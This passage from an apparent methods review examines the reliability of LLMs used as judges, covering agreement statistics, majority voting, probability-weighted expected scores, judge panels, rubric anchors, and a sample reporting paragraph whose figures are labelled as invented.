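| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

All of these are below 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement. Using up to ten runs made no significant difference to alpha. Some of the inconsistency probably comes from the task, since the human judges on MT-Bench had an alpha of only 0.48 with one another. On SummEval, where the judges graded summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, all three had very low alphas for fluency. If most of the summaries were fluent, the judges would have had few real differences to find.

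The next table compares the balanced accuracy of three ways of getting a verdict on SummaC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Single run, mean ± SD | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

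The majority vote improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points and, for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, beat the best single run. Voting helps on documents the judge usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. With three votes, a 70% chance of being right rises to 78%, but a 30% chance falls to 22%. This explains why five votes helped so little in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, where the judges mostly repeated their errors.

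Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance, but the evidence for this is weak. The losses were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, and none was larger than the standard deviation between sampled runs of the same judge, so another sampled run could easily have scored as low. All three changes were in the same direction, but that would happen a quarter of the time by chance.

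The results support a narrower claim, that making a judge return the same verdict every time hides its uncertainty. With sampling off, Llama's alpha should rise from 0.33 to nearly 1, yet its accuracy was 58.4%, no better than before. Someone who saw only the new alpha would think the judge had improved greatly. The experiment doesn't show how useful the hidden variation was, because Haldar and Hockenmaier didn't check whether the judges were wrong more often on the summaries where their verdicts changed.

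Schroeder and Wood-Doughty raised the same objection in 2024, when they proposed measuring judges with McDonald's omega, a reliability coefficient from psychological testing. It estimates how much of the variance in repeated judgments comes from one common factor. Three small judges picked the best of five answers 100 times per question. Omega was between 0.42 and 0.80 at temperatures from 0.25 to 1, and 1 at temperature 0, where all runs were identical. Omega is designed for numerical scores, but these judges chose among lettered options, so alpha would have suited the data better. For numerical grades, the ICC is simpler than omega.

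### Taking the expected score from the probabilities

If a judge writes its score without reasoning first, one call can replace many runs. The software reads the probability of each possible score and calculates the expected score, which is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability. For the flood summary at temperature 1, this gives the long-run mean of 7.3. Only small differences in the server's arithmetic can change this number between calls. The probabilities also give the judge's SD, 0.557, which shows how much its sampled scores would vary.

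Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared how well the expected score and the most likely score identified which of two responses people preferred, with half credit for a tie. They used four judges that are now old. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 9 without an explanation, using the expected score instead of the most likely one raised accuracy on the RewardBench test set from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

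Most of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs, and the expected score picked the right one in 72% of those. This accounts for 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4 points gained. On a finer scale of 1 to 99, GPT-4o still produced ties in 20% of pairs.

Later work supports the method. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that expected scores usually outperform the most likely scores. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) computes a similar score for yes-or-no verdicts by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". It leaves sampled verdicts out of its main comparison because they produce many ties and discard most of the information about ranking.

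The main obstacle is that the method needs a judge that returns probabilities. One commercial service that *Auditing the Judge* examined returns them for only the 20 most likely tokens. That is normally enough for a scale of 1 to 10, but it can cut off part of the distribution on a scale of 0 to 100. Several tokens can also stand for the same answer, such as "Yes" and "yes", and the software has to add up their probabilities. If the judge reasons before scoring, the expected score will still vary between runs.

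### Panels of prompts and panels of judges

A panel averages the scores from several versions of the prompt or from several models. Scale AI uses one judge with three equivalent prompts, each worded differently, and reports that this cut the variance of its results by at least 50%. Averaging any three independent gradings would cut the variance by 67%, so three runs of a single prompt might have done as well, but Scale AI doesn't report that comparison. Unlike repeated runs, different wordings also average out the effect of any one wording on the scores.

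A panel of different models can reduce the biases of individual judges, provided that their biases differ. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking language models on custom tasks, applies the Spearman–Brown formula to such panels, using the average correlation between pairs of judges as the reliability of a single judge. With an average correlation of 0.5, three judges give a reliability of 0.75. But judges also agree when they make the same mistake, and this agreement raises the calculated reliability.

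In Kiuchi and colleagues' counselling study, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all rated overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.17 to 1.93 points on a scale of 1 to 5. A panel of all four would have scored 1.5 points too high, a larger error than that of Claude Opus 4.8 alone. Repeated runs wouldn't have exposed this shared bias. The ICC for single runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.96 across judges and the qualities they rated, and a high ICC did not guarantee closeness to the experts.

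The members of a panel can also differ greatly in severity. In a second test, del Campo and colleagues had four models grade ten plans by each of the four. Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT-5's plans an average of 19.75 out of 26, while GPT-5 gave them 10.75. Two judges ranked o3's plans highest, and the other two ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro's highest. Only broad differences in the relative levels were stable, although the paper calls the levels stable without that qualification. With ten plans per average, some of the reordering could be due to chance. Every member of a panel should therefore grade every document, because a system's average will rise if the severe judge fails to return scores for it.

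Weighting the judges may help a little. JudgeMoE combines the judges' probability distributions with weights that vary by example. It raised the rank correlation by an average of 0.039 over the strongest single judge in each test, with gains in 12 of 16 cases. Liu and colleagues also found that the best way to combine judges depends on the task and on which judges are available. A panel costs at least as much as the same number of runs, and it is harder to maintain because providers may change or withdraw any of its members.

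### Anchors, scales and reference answers

An anchor is a description or example of a particular grade. Clear anchors might reduce spread by defining where one grade ends and the next begins, and they can lead a judge to use the whole scale. *Taming Variability* (2025) includes one poor, one middling and one good example in its prompt to keep scores from bunching together on a 0–100 scale.

The evidence that examples make a judge more consistent is weak. When Haldar and Hockenmaier added ten labelled examples to their SummaC prompt, Qwen 3's alpha went from 0.788 to 0.780 and Llama's from 0.326 to 0.325. Asking the judges to reason step by step made no real difference either. The examples illustrated only two labels, so the result may not apply to examples that anchor a scale with many grades.

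The scale matters too, but no scale is best everywhere. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found the closest agreement between judges and people on 0–5. Liu and colleagues found that the best range changed with the judge and the dataset. As systems improve, their scores can also gather near the top of a short scale, as AutoSurvey's five-point rubric shows, making the systems harder to tell apart.

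Anyone revising a rubric should test the old and new versions on the same documents and compare their ICCs, not just their run-to-run SDs. Wording that makes a judge use more of the scale may increase the variation both between documents and between runs. If both SDs double, the judge will look less steady but will rank documents just as reliably as before. Scores from the new version should also agree with human marks at least as well as scores from the old one.

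Giving the judge a correct answer and asking only whether the response matches it can make verdicts far more repeatable. In Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's study, omega was about 0.99 on such a task. The questions also differed from those in their other tests, so the reference answers may not explain all of the gain. The judges marked only about 4% of the answers as correct, so many may have been easy to reject. A reference answer also doesn't help with an essay or a literature survey, where many different texts could deserve the same grade.

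### Steady judges that disagree with people

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* shows that a judge can be very steady and very inaccurate. Nine people and the study's two small judges graded the same 300 short responses on a scale of 0 to 100. The judges' prompt explained what each 20-point band meant.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
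| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Disagreement among the human graders can't explain these results, because the average correlation between two graders was 0.967. Variation between runs can't explain them either, because the judges' average SDs were below 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. Averaging more runs would therefore have changed almost nothing.

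LLaMA-3-8B was the more consistent judge, but its scores were further from the human scores. Two judges are too few to establish a general trade-off between consistency and accuracy. The judges clearly differ in average distance from the human scores, but the confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap heavily. Both judges are small and old, and all the responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so current judges may well do better. The study still shows that a low spread can't replace a comparison with human scores.

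### Noise to remove or information to report

Scale AI treats the spread in judge scores as noise that prevents engineers from seeing whether a change improved their product. Averaging the scores is the right response for that purpose, because an engineer comparing two versions of a chatbot needs a precise difference between averages and doesn't need to know how uncertain the score for any single answer is.

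*The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends reporting the uncertainty as well as combining several runs. Reporting it is useful if the spread in a document's scores reveals something about the document, and there is some evidence that it does. When the judges in that study scored the two answers to each question separately, the average gap was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. When they compared the same answers directly, they often picked a winner anyway, and their choices often changed between runs on questions where the scores were nearly equal. The changing verdicts suggested that the answers were close in quality, and a majority vote would have turned many of these near-ties into wins.

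A large spread is a reason to check a document's grade, but grades that barely vary can also be wrong. LLaMA-3-8B repeated nearly all its scores and was wrong by 28 points on average, so even a document with identical scores may need checking.

The two approaches conflict only when the same score is used both to compare systems and to make decisions about individual documents. Averages over runs are best for comparing systems. For decisions about individual documents, one rule is to grade each document three times and send it to a person if the scores fall on both sides of the pass mark. With a pass mark of 8, the flood summary would go to a person 68% of the time. With a pass mark of 7, which it reaches in 95% of runs, it would go to a person only 14% of the time. If the judge's probabilities are available, one call is enough, and the rule could flag any document with a 10% to 90% chance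 of passing. Making the judge return the same score every time is the worst option for these decisions, because it hides which documents are borderline.

### A model paragraph for reporting a check

A published check should give enough detail for readers to repeat it and to judge whether the spread matters for the comparison. The following example uses invented figures:

> The judge, example-judge-2026-09-15, ran at temperature 0.7 on one provider from 2 to 4 November 2026, with response caching off. Systems A and B each summarized the same 30 reports, and the judge graded each of the 60 summaries five times on a scale from 1 to 10. All 300 replies contained a readable score. The pooled SD of a single run was 0.42 points. Over five runs, the median range was 1 point and the largest was 3. The ICC was 0.82 for one run and 0.96 for the average of five. System A's average score was 0.31 points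 higher than system B's (95% interval 0.05 to 0.57, from the 30 paired differences between five-run averages). The supplementary file lists the score from every run.
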